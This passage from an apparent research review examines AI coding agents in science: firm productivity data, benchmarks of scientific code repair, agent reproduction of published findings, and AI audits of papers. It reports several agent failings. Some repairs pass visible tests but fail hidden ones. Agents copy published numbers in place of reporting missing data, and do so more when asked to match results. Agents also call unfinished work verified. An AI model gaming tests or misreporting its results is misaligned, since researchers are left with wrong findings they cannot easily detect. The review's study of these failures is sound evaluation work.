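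After firms adopted agents, they added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that other programmers can review before they become part of a project. But the number of completed tickets, which count as done only once the code is in use, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether the firms were taking on bigger tasks, Chen and Stratton estimated how long an engineer would need for each ticket. They found no sign that the tickets had grown.

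Review delayed much of the extra code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Some of the delay may come from having more code to read, but the additional revisions suggest that the code also needed more work. Chen and Stratton's economic model allows for both explanations, because AI can change the quantity and the quality of the code that reaches reviewers.

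*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) found that Microsoft engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's command-line agent in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted through the four months of the study. Merging adds a change to the project, so this work had already passed any review. But the gain may not mean that engineers finished more work, because pull requests rose by a similar 23% at the 718 firms, where completed tickets did not rise significantly. Savelieva acknowledges that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

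Review is a bottleneck only if someone does it. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 software projects and found that reviews became faster and less detailed after agents arrived. The same happened in projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. Developers who worked with agents also wrote much longer descriptions of their changes and tested somewhat more. These findings may differ from those at the 718 firms because a company can require a careful review before it releases code, while volunteers on a public project may just approve the change.

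The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 provides another test, though of a narrower question: whether developers get more done with a stronger model. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers did not visibly slow down when they lost access. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 after it came back.

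This measure had little room to improve, however, because over 90% of the developers' pull requests were already being merged within a week before Fable 5 came out. Developers had merged 95% of a sample of about 2,000 themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A better model might have produced cleaner code or solved harder problems without changing the merge rate. Hua also looked at how many pull requests developers got merged each week, which has more room to rise. After developers upgraded to newer Claude models, the estimated change was a 2.4% increase, with an interval from a 4.9% decrease to a 10.2% increase. The results suggest that the latest model may add little to ordinary work, but they don't show what would happen if developers had no agent, because everyone in the study had a capable one throughout.

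### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A large speedup in coding can have a small effect on a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 working days, 30 of them spent on code. An agent that makes coding five times faster cuts those 30 days to 6, so the project takes 76 days, a saving of 24%. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 70 days. If coding takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, and checking the agent's work adds a share *c*, the new total is 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* + *c* of the original time.

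| Scenario | Coding | Checking | Everything else | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an agent | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Coding five times faster | 6 | 10 | 60 | 76 |
| The same, with twice as much checking | 6 | 20 | 60 | 86 |
| The same, with 3.4 times as much checking | 6 | 34 | 60 | 100 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but 30% for coding is close to the 27.6% of research time that Anthropic's study of Claude sessions attributed to data analysis. Doubling the time spent on checking reduces the saving from 24% to 14%, and another 14 days of checking would eliminate the rest. A researcher who skips this checking would still finish in 76 days, but partly because nobody looked for mistakes. Liao and colleagues similarly argue that speeding up some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain slow.

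Anthropic's staff have run into this limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees now spend time building tools to track what their agents are doing. Output per person still rose, and the company wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts.

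The limit is also less severe when a computer can check the results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's 11-week assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. The estimate also rests mostly on tasks with clear answers. A laboratory can run a benchmark overnight to test whether a new model is better, but no such test exists for an article about the minimum wage.

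### Why more projects have not become more papers

The simplest explanation for the trial's result is that six months was too short for faster work to produce more papers. With the 24% saving from the example above, a project that normally takes 18 months would still take almost 14, so one started in April wouldn't produce a paper by October. An agent can also speed up projects that are already under way, but this only adds papers within six months if those projects are nearly finished. If writing, comments from colleagues and revisions usually take more than six months after the main analysis, faster analysis could not have increased submissions during the trial. The participants' free access also ended after two months, so some may have started a project with an agent and continued without one.

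The trial counted papers when researchers submitted or posted them, so publication delays at journals can't explain the missing papers. Peer review could matter only indirectly, for instance if researchers were busy revising older articles.

Checking may have taken up some of the time saved, as Google's survey of scientists suggests. The researchers with Claude Code also used AI more for robustness checks. Those checks might improve a paper but delay it, since someone must interpret each additional result and decide whether it belongs in the article.

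Writing is another likely constraint, because most of the social scientists in Anthropic's first survey did not use AI to draft prose. A researcher who finishes three analyses instead of two but writes no faster will mainly accumulate unwritten results. Agents can draft articles too, and if more researchers let them, the number of papers could rise quickly, which would make it even more important that someone checks the analysis and its interpretation.

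It is also possible that many of the additional projects should never become papers. With an agent, a researcher can test an idea in an afternoon and drop it if the data don't support it. Before agents, the same idea might have stayed a note in a file, which nobody would have counted as a project. Trying more ideas and abandoning the weak ones early would be a real benefit, but the trial would show it as more projects and no more papers.

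The delay between starting a project and finishing a paper and the small number of papers per person are enough to explain the trial's result. But at the 718 firms, completed work also rose much less than code, and a long publication process cannot explain that gap because software tickets typically take days or weeks. This is a reason to doubt that all of the additional projects will lead to papers. If research works similarly, the number of papers will rise over the next year or two, but by less than the 14% increase in projects.

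## How often is the scientific code that agents write correct?

Nobody has measured how often agents get everyday scientific code right. In an August 2026 test of difficult repairs to scientific software, the best agent fully solved just under half of the problems, although its code passed nearly all the tests the agent was shown. Agents do much better on routine statistics, but their mistakes there can be hard to notice.

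### Errors that leave no sign

A silent error is harder to notice than a crash because the code still runs and produces a plausible but wrong result. If an online shop adds up an order incorrectly, a customer will probably complain. But a scientist usually computes a number because nobody knows it yet, so there may be nothing to compare it with. Tests may not catch the error, because an agent that gets a formula wrong can write the same formula into its test.

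Missing values are a common cause of errors. In pandas, a widely used Python library for tables of data, the sum function by default skips blank entries without warning. Suppose an agent uses it to add up full-time and part-time staff in Card and Krueger's restaurant survey. A restaurant that reported ten full-time workers and left the part-time question blank gets a total of ten. One that left both blank gets zero, the same as a restaurant that has closed.

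Such zeros can cause an error larger than the effect under study. If ten restaurants each employ 20 people at the time of both surveys, but two leave the second survey blank, recording the blanks as zeros lowers average employment from 20 to 16. That apparent loss of four jobs per restaurant is larger than the gain of 2.30 that Card and Krueger estimated. Dropping the two restaurants gives the correct average of 20. But if their managers had stopped answering because they were laying people off, dropping them would hide the losses. Many regression commands drop incomplete rows by default, and the only sign may be a smaller number of observations in the output.

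People also make silent errors, including in published software. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) lists many examples. Nilearn, a brain imaging library, transfers numbered brain regions from a scan onto a map of the brain's surface. The numbers are only labels, but Nilearn could average them, turning regions 3 and 7 into region 5, which may be somewhere else entirely. NMRTrans, which processes nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, had a reversed filter that hid the real peaks and kept the blank filler around them. Both programs could still return output in the right format.

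### A benchmark of hard repairs

Xu and colleagues turned such defects into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Its 119 tasks come from 98 code repositories in 20 fields. Chemistry has the most, with 24, and six fields have one each. The average task involves about 80,000 lines of code, and the reference solution adds 118 lines on average.

For each task, the agent receives the code as it stood before the repair, a description of the problem, the scientific definitions it needs, and public tests that it can run any number of times. The project's history is missing, so the agent can't look up the original fix there. After the agent submits its changes, a separate system runs private tests that the agent hasn't seen. These use different data sizes, input orders and extreme values, partly to catch solutions that fit only the public tests. A task counts as solved if every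 private test passes.

In one task, the agent must reconcile two descriptions of the same crystal. A crystal repeats in all directions, so a program stores only one block of atoms and treats it as surrounded by copies of itself. The choice of block is partly arbitrary. A block twice as long, with twice as many atoms, describes the same crystal, so the energy per atom must be the same. The agent reads the problem statement and scientific context, edits the code, and runs the public tests to check whether the two descriptions now agree.

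Suppose the public test compares the energy of a block with that of a block twice as long. An agent could pass it by dividing the larger block's energy by two. If a private test doubles the block in two directions, the larger block has four times as many atoms, and the answer is wrong by a factor of two. Dividing by the number of atoms would pass both tests. Someone who saw only the public result could not tell which repair the agent had made.

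The benchmark contains three kinds of task. In 52 issue-driven tasks, the agent repairs a known bug from a description of its symptoms. In 49 expert-exploratory tasks, it receives a working analysis with an anomaly, such as a biased result, and has to find the cause. The other 18 are engineering-integration tasks, which require it to connect several parts of a program, for example from loading the data to solving the equations. Xu and colleagues tested eight agents, including these five:

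| Model | Public tests passed | Private tests passed | Tasks solved | Issue-driven | Expert-exploratory | Engineering-integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% | 38.5% | 65.3% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 73.2% | 42.0% | 26.9% | 57.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 75.6% | 40.3% | 34.6% | 46.9% | 38.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.3% | 66.3% | 35.3% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 38.9% |
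| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6% | 51.8% | 14.3% | 5.8% | 24.5% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of how public tests can miss errors. Its repairs passed every public test on all 119 tasks, but 69 of the repairs failed at least one private test.

The scoring counts a repair that handles nine cases out of ten as a failure. Opus 5 passed three quarters of the private tests on average and rarely broke anything that had worked before. But strict scoring makes sense for research software, because users don't know which of their own cases a partial repair will get wrong.

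The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. With 119 tasks, the margin of error on Opus 5's score is about nine percentage points either way. Its apparent weakness compared with DeepSeek on the integration tasks is a difference of only three tasks, with five solved against eight. Surprisingly, all eight agents did better on the unexplained anomalies than on the known bugs, possibly because Xu and colleagues had reduced the bug reports to a vague description of the symptoms.

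### Four ways to fail

Xu and colleagues also sorted the eight agents' 639 failed repairs by hand into four categories, by mechanism. Their paper doesn't describe individual attempts, but the benchmark's tasks show how each kind of failure could arise.

Missing scientific knowledge accounts for 28% of the failures and was the most common problem for Opus 5. One task concerns a satellite navigation package that calculates a receiver's position from the travel times of signals. The Earth turns while a signal travels, so the program must rotate the satellites' positions to match the moment of reception. An agent unaware of this could write tidy code that returns plausible coordinates about 30 metres from the correct position.

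In 15% of the failures, the agent fixed a symptom instead of its cause. For example, Pynite, a structural engineering program, calculates how far a frame bends under a load. An unstable frame would collapse, so its equations have no valid solution, but the program could still return ordinary-looking displacements. An agent might add a rule that rejects displacements above some limit. That would remove the bad result in the example, but the program still wouldn't check whether the frame is stable, and it could accept a different unstable frame whose displacements stay below the limit. Opus 5 made only two errors of this kind.

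Incomplete repairs were the largest group, at 33%. Satpy, a package for weather satellite images, uses the satellite's height to correct the apparent position of clouds seen at an angle. It gets the height from several sources, some in metres and others in kilometres. An agent that converts the units in one place may fix the images in the bug report but leave every other source wrong.

The remaining 24% were failures to generalize. Osprey analyzes brain scans that measure the concentrations of chemicals. Some scans consist of two partial spectra and others of four, and each partial spectrum needs the correct sign before the program combines them. A repair that handles only two works on the example but gives wrong concentrations for a scan with four.

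These percentages are rough because the boundaries between the groups are unclear. The Osprey repair, for example, could also count as incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 48 incomplete repairs and only six failures to generalize, while every other agent had at least 11 failures to generalize. That difference may reflect how the team classified the failures as much as how the agent worked. The gap between public and private results is firmer evidence that agents fix the case they are given more reliably than the underlying problem.

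### When scientific guidance misleads

If missing knowledge causes so many failures, supplying it should reduce them. Xu and colleagues tested this on 91 tasks where they could separate scientific guidance from the other material. Two agents attempted the tasks with and without the guidance, which included principles, equations, excerpts from papers, expert diagnoses and suggested repairs. The code, tests, symptoms and essential definitions stayed the same.

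DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weaker model, solved 21 tasks with guidance and 15 without. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with guidance and 33 without, although guidance slightly raised the share of private tests it passed. Either difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek solved nine tasks only with guidance and three only without. If guidance made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven. GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight tasks only with guidance and twelve only without, and a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time.

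An agent often gets different results when it repeats the same task. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had fourteen agents attempt scientific coding tasks at least three times each. In 28% of agent-task pairs, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure.

The cases Xu and colleagues inspected are better evidence that guidance can mislead. Some guidance supplied facts that the code doesn't show, such as how a result should behave in an extreme case. But it could also make the agent focus on one explanation. If a note attributes an anomaly to a unit conversion, an agent may find a questionable conversion, correct it, see the public tests pass and stop before finding the real cause. Guidance also led agents to make changes outside the scope of the task. The notes were genuine scientific material without planted mistakes, so even accurate advice can mislead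 an agent if it doesn't quite fit the problem.

Based on the experiment, Vaughan recommends in the blog post *SWE-bench Science* (2026) that researchers limit the scientific context in an agent's instruction file to verified facts, such as that all energies are in electronvolts, or leave it out. This is sensible but goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment didn't compare verified with unverified guidance. Researchers may also do better to give the agent a property that the result must have, which it can test, than to suggest a cause.

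### Newer models and ordinary analyses

The benchmark's public leaderboard had the same leader on August 24, 2026, according to Vaughan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score had risen to 46.2%, with seven more tasks solved than in the paper.

Other benchmarks cover newer models. Geng and colleagues selected 85 hard tasks from five programs that simulate stars, plasmas, oceans and the atmosphere. The agents had an hour to repair defective code or rebuild a missing part. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1%, Opus 5 64.6% and GPT-6 Astra 63.1%, while most of the fifteen agents solved less than 40%. The top three are too close to rank. Of these three, Xu and colleagues tested only Opus 5, and neither of the others was clearly better than it.

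Most of the failures by Fable and Astra that Geng and colleagues reviewed happened because the agent's code followed a different numerical convention from the reference program. The team acknowledges that some of these conventions could be legitimate alternatives. Even so, a function can corrupt the results of a larger program that expects a different convention.

EconoTimes (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks*, describes a test in which agents started with working scientific programs and had up to 12 hours to improve each one. Each agent had one attempt per task, and hidden test cases determined the score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than an expert's solution on 86 of the 100 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81. This shows that agents can now beat specialists when a computer can score the output. It doesn't give an error rate,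 because a program can score higher than the expert's and still contain mistakes.

Agents also usually produced correct programs in *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where 16 agents tried to make existing programs faster. Each agent succeeded in producing a correct program for at least 26 of the 32 tasks. The programs weren't specifically scientific, but the result is consistent with those of the software projects in which an older program's output defined the right answer.

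The same model can score very well or poorly depending on which tasks are chosen. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Opus 5 solved 97% of a well-known set of bugs in general software. Part of the gap between that score and the scientific results is misleading. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) found that this older benchmark has flawed tests and that some of its material had leaked into models' training data. Terminal-Bench's *Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1* (2026), a set of 70 research workflows, was designed to produce low scores. Its reviewers accepted only tasks that leading agents could not already solve easily.

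| Benchmark | Tasks | Success rate of Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in general software | 97.0% |
| ScienceIDE-Hard | Repairs and missing parts in five simulation programs | 64.6% |
| SWE-bench Science | Repairs in 98 scientific repositories | 47.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research workflows selected to be difficult | 30.0% |

These figures don't measure how often an agent's regression is wrong. Most everyday analysis consists of short scripts that call well-tested packages, and agents rarely have to find a hidden fault in 80,000 lines of someone else's code. Galiani and colleagues' agent succeeded on 97% of their statistical tasks, which is probably closer to ordinary experience. Some benchmark failures are also harmless in practice. For example, when an agent runs out of time, the failure is visible and nobody will publish the result.

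In other ways, everyday work is harder than benchmark tasks. A benchmark task comes with a careful problem statement and tests, while a researcher may provide a folder of files and one sentence. Small error rates also add up over a long analysis. If a script has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, about 18% of its scripts will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. Unlike a benchmark's creators, the researcher has no private tests to show which scripts are wrong.

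### Code that a scientist needs to understand

Sceptics argue that scientists shouldn't delegate code they need to understand. In an empirical study, the code is the only complete statement of the method. An article may define employment as full-time equivalents, but the script determines how blank entries are handled. A researcher who has neither written nor read the code can't explain the result to a referee or judge whether a criticism would change that result. Writing the code also makes researchers look at their data. Someone who has to decide how to handle five restaurants with blank entries learns that the blanks exist and may ask why.

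A common argument is that much research code is far easier to check than to write. Ewels, for example, accepted RustQC because its output matched that of the older tools. Scientists also run regressions in Stata without reading its source code. On this view, they need to understand what the program should produce, and writing routine code takes time away from science. Terminal-Bench's organizers hope that agents will free researchers to interpret and validate results.

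The comparison with Stata is limited because thousands of people use its regression command, and many of them would notice if it were wrong, while an agent's script for cleaning one dataset may have only one user. RustQC's output could also be checked against fifteen older programs, but a new analysis often has no earlier program to check against.

Both sides have a point, but about different code. A researcher can delegate a file converter or a faster version of an old program and compare the outputs. The code that decides who belongs in the sample and what each variable means is harder to check without reading it. In the survey that Alizadeh and colleagues used, for example, leaving out one line could cause the value that marks missing income to be treated as an actual income. This part of an analysis is often short. In a project the size of the restaurant study, it might be a few dozen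 lines, which a researcher can read in full even after delegating everything else.

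## Can agents reproduce published findings and uncover errors in them?

Agents can usually regenerate a published result if working code and complete data are available, and they can often rebuild an analysis from the article's description alone. Judging whether the original result was right is much harder. In 2026, AI audits flagged problems in thousands of articles, but a flagged problem can be anything from a rounding difference to a false conclusion, and specialists found that some of the supposed errors were the AI's mistakes.

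### Running the authors' code

Reproducing a finding means obtaining the published result again from the same data. The simplest way is to rerun the authors' code, which leading journals in economics and political science require them to publish with their data as a replication package. Rerunning it can still fail, because the scripts often refer to folders on the author's computer or need other software that has since changed.

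*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Each task asks for a specific result, such as a regression coefficient. The team first ran each paper's code by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same each time, so a wrong answer suggests an error by the agent rather than a broken replication package. Ten tasks are impossible because data or code is missing, and the correct answer is to report that.

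Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right in 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got every task right in 35.8% of the papers. Much of the gap came from setting up the software. Codex could not get the code to finish in 17.8% of tasks, often because an R package was missing or a file path existed only on the author's machine, while Claude Code fixed every such problem. When Codex did produce an answer, it was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

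An agent could also score well by repeating published numbers from its training data. The team had removed titles and authors' names from the packages and blocked web searches. It then asked the agents to identify the papers. Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for six of the 54, and Codex for none. Claude Code also did about as well on papers published after its training data ended (96.2%) as on earlier ones (93.3%).

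These results make memorization an unlikely explanation for the high scores, but another test suggests that agents do better when they know who wrote a paper. On 28 social science packages from an older benchmark, both agents got 100% of tasks right when they could see the names. With the names removed, Claude Code got 88.9% right and Codex 76.5%. Agents may therefore look more capable than they are when they check a well-known paper with the names visible.

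Giving the agents the article had a similar effect. It helped slightly with the possible tasks, but on the impossible ones the agents often copied the published number instead of reporting that the data were missing. In a third condition, the prompt also invited them to try other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the article.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
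|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and article | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| The same, with a request to match the article | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

The percentages for the impossible tasks come from only ten tasks, which each agent attempted three times. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute both agents' decline in performance to the request to match the article, but Claude Code's performance had already declined when it received the article without that request. The request does seem to have made Codex perform worse. It is safer to withhold the article until the agent has saved its own numbers.

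Newer models may do better at both tasks. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared by September 2026. These included six of the eleven findings about deception or models telling users what they want to hear.

Ordinary replication packages are less complete than those in the benchmark. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI-assisted system that reran analyses from 92 studies and succeeded with 87% of them. The rest failed because their materials were incomplete. Human researchers have had similar success. In *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur et al. had researchers recheck 110 articles from leading journals, and over 85% of the results reproduced. The two rates measure different things, but they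 suggest that missing files now limit this kind of checking more than the agents' skill does.

### Rebuilding the analysis from the article

Rerunning a paper's code repeats any mistakes in it. If a script treats 999,996, the value that marks missing income, as a real income, an agent that runs the script will get the same wrong result as the paper. Writing new code from the paper's description can expose such an error, and it also tests whether the paper explains the method well enough for others to follow.

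*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses agents to reproduce published findings. One language model reads the article and writes a description of the methods that contains no results. It also copies the layout of each table, and the system blanks out the numbers. An agent then receives the description, the blank tables and the data, and writes a Python script to fill in each table. It can't see the article or the original code. In early versions that did show the results, agents often copied them, so the system searches the scripts for numbers that the agent typed in rather than computed. Finally, a program compares every cell with the original.

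The test used 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication, which organizes reproductions by researchers, had already classified as fully reproducible. Together they contain 222 usable tables with about 14,000 entries. The three best agents produced coefficients that had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 did better in OpenCode, an open-source harness, than in two others. Kohler's team traced the advantage to OpenCode using far more tokens, which also made it slower and more expensive.

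Both measures are lenient. Guessing would get the sign right about half the time. A confidence interval allows for variation between samples, but the agent had the same data as the original study. For example, Card and Krueger estimated 2.30 extra employees per restaurant, with an interval from roughly 0 to 4.7. If the agent's analysis gave 0.5, it would count as agreeing, even though repeating their method correctly would give 2.30.

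To find out why numbers differed, Kohler and colleagues had another agent compare the original code with the new code and trace each discrepancy to one of four causes. Two come from the original study, whose package may lack some of the data or whose article may omit or contradict what the code does. If the article in the restaurant study didn't mention the permanently closed restaurants, for example, an agent would have to guess whether to include them. The other two come from the AI system. The first model may omit a detail from the article, or the agent may misunderstand or ignore the description it receives.

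Most errors came from vague articles, and fewer from agents misreading or disregarding instructions. An AI made these attributions and another AI checked them, so the exact split is uncertain. The line between the two causes is also partly a matter of opinion, because a specialist may consider a step too obvious to mention. Still, the papers had all passed a human check of their code, so a code package can work even when the article fails to describe what it does.

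*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports a larger test in which language models reanalyzed 180 studies and produced effect sizes for 169. They reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80% of cases, but their estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%. Giving the models more detail about the methods made no meaningful difference, which is surprising if vague articles are the main problem. Perhaps even the longer descriptions left out the choices that mattered. A different estimate is not necessarily an error, because there can be several reasonable ways to test one hypothesis.

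### What a flag means

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran the largest check of published economics so far, starting from the original authors' code. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, they collected every available replication package since 2000 from the five leading general economics journals. Across the 4,452 packages, their workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

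A discrepancy here is a difference between the workflow's result and the published one. It could come from a typing error in a table, a package that contains an older version of the data, or a bug that changes the article's conclusion. The workflow could also have run the wrong script. Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a check on whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly. They describe the results as provisional, particularly for appendices, and say that the workflow is not meant to evaluate articles.

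The abstract and introduction don't break down the flags by seriousness or give the share that a person has confirmed. Many articles can also be flagged even if nearly every number is right. The papers Kohler's team used average 296 table entries each. If one entry in 200 failed to match, and mismatches occurred independently, about 77% of papers with that many entries would contain at least one mismatch. Real mismatches tend to cluster, since one missing file can affect a whole table, but the literature could still be mostly sound even with 3,460 flagged articles.

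Two smaller exercises give a better idea of how many problems matter. In the human check of 110 articles, about 25% of the studies had coding errors, excluding minor issues such as missing packages, according to an early abstract in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024). The other exercise is an AI review that *The Economist* organized with Refine, a company that sells research verification. Refine ran several AI models on 100 random papers that the top five journals had accepted in 2026, and had a person look over the serious errors. The review produced 4,158 flags, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error, according to the results quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026).

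At that rate, about 450 of the 4,452 articles would have a grave error. This is a guess, because Refine checked only recent papers and also flagged problems of interpretation, but it is probably closer than 3,460 to the number of articles with grave errors.

Schwartz's team also tested how much results depend on small parts of the data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit, such as one country in a comparison of countries, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. The estimate either reversed its sign or more than doubled, which would be alarming for an article's main finding.

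A fragile estimate may not matter if the result is minor. Suppose an article reports that a policy added 0.1 jobs per restaurant, and removing one restaurant turns this into a loss of 0.05. The estimate has changed by 150%, but the conclusion is still that the policy had practically no effect. An article can easily contain an estimate like this, since the papers in Kohler's test had an average of 107 regression coefficients. A fragile estimate also doesn't imply a mistake, because the calculations may be correct and one unusual case may strongly influence the result.

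Experts disagree about whether fragility undermines a finding. In 2001 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson published a famous article on how colonial institutions affected countries' later wealth. David Albouy challenged its data in 2012. In *Seeking scientific consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues asked 352 experts whether the original result had survived his challenge. The experts reached no consensus, though they leaned slightly towards Albouy. In a case like this, there is no agreed answer to score an agent against.

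### False accusations

AI has become very good at finding errors in papers known to contain them. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how often AI systems detect errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The best systems of early 2025 found about 30% of the errors. In July 2026, one system found 99% when a paper had a single error, though detection was worse in papers with several. The systems' stated confidence was too unreliable to show when a human could skip the review.

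An AI that finds nearly every real error can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and the AI flags 99 of them. If it also flags one in ten of the 900 sound papers, 90 of the 189 flagged papers, almost half, would be false alarms. That share rises as serious errors become rarer, so a tool that works well on papers known to contain mistakes can perform badly on a journal with few serious errors.

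In November 2026, an audit of astrophysics using Claude Opus 5.5 announced 872 major errors in published papers. The errors came from a close look at 659 papers. The publicity mentioned 50,000 audited papers, but most of those were only screened for things like plagiarism and chatbot text, and the screening found very little. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the 872 errors. The first on the list concerned a claim that simulations of galaxies match observations. Torrey thought the wording was a little generous but supported by the evidence, and found that the AI's correction relied on a calibration that specialists generally avoid. He had co-written a paper critical of the claim, so he was not simply defending it. A few cases can't establish an error rate for all 872, but a debatable choice of words should not be the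 first entry on a list of major errors.

The stakes are higher when an audit targets individual researchers. In late October, shortly before the US midterm elections, an anonymous author published an audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists known for their work on inequality and taxing the rich. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately examined every paper and its data, and a third agent tried to refute their findings. Cowen (2026) publicized the results in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* and called for a "radical revaluation" of the work. The audit listed 2,035 problems and graded 147 of them, about 7%, as serious enough to change a headline number.

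The audit also reported that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction exaggerated the papers' claims. This imbalance would suggest bias if it were real, because honest mistakes should fall in both directions, but the grading could have produced some of it. The third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's main claim. A mistake that made the claim look too weak would not undermine it, so it might have received a lower grade.

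Kelkar (2026) points out in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that outsiders could not check the audit, because its author had shared neither code nor data. Zucman replied that other researchers had scrutinized the audited work for years and that its code and data were public. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replication in general, argued that the missing materials were reason enough to ignore the audit. Unreliable audits also give researchers a reason not to share their data, since those who do are the easiest to audit.

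### What cheap checking could change

Researchers have had little incentive to check one another's work. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) explains that a replication benefits everyone, but it takes the person doing it a long time, is hard to publish and can damage their career. Most articles have therefore kept the standing they gained when a journal accepted them, whether or not anyone ever ran the code.

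Agents greatly reduce the time needed to check published findings, which could make an article's standing depend more on how well its results hold up in later checks. A reader could rerun an analysis before citing it. If someone discovered a bug in a common statistics package, an agent could rerun the analyses in every article that had used it and list the results that change. Checks could also go beyond the original data. Schwartz's team mentions a project by Muravyev that rebuilds the main results of 1,328 finance articles and re-estimates 1,005 of them on data from later years. If a result also holds in those years, it gains support that rerunning the old code on the original data could not provide.

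Making papers easier to check does not reduce the time an author needs to answer an accusation. Refine's 42 flags per paper could take days to work through, and journals would face the same burden on a larger scale. A useful flag would come with the script that produced it, an estimate of how much the suspected error changes the main result, and the judgement of someone who knows the field. Pielke similarly argues that people who publish replications must open their own work to scrutiny.

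Kelkar expects AI review to help when researchers use it cooperatively and to produce endless disputes when opponents use it to attack each other's work. The most cooperative time to check is before publication, when the author can fix a mistake without a public accusation. Some of these checks don't need AI. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) describes a tool that runs on the researcher's own machine and by default uses no language model. Metacheck looks for missing files, paths that work only on the author's computer and libraries that the code fails to load, then tries to confirm that the code produces the numbers in the manuscript. It could catch many of the faults that stopped Codex from running the benchmark's packages, but it would pass a script that consistently reproduces the wrong income figures.

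## Can an agent judge its own work?

Agents can fix many of their mistakes once someone points them out, but they rarely find them unprompted, so an agent's statement that a task is finished or verified is weak evidence that it is. In an October 2026 benchmark, agents failed to notice errors in their own earlier code about 95% of the time. A second agent catches some errors the first one misses, but both can miss the same errors, and a persuasive write-up can mislead the reviewer.

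### A physics paper in two weeks

In the last two weeks of December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a complete calculation in particle physics and write the paper. Under the rules he describes in *Vibe Physics*, an essay published by Anthropic, Schwartz could give Claude Code only written instructions. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in work by GPT and Gemini if he had guided them by text alone.

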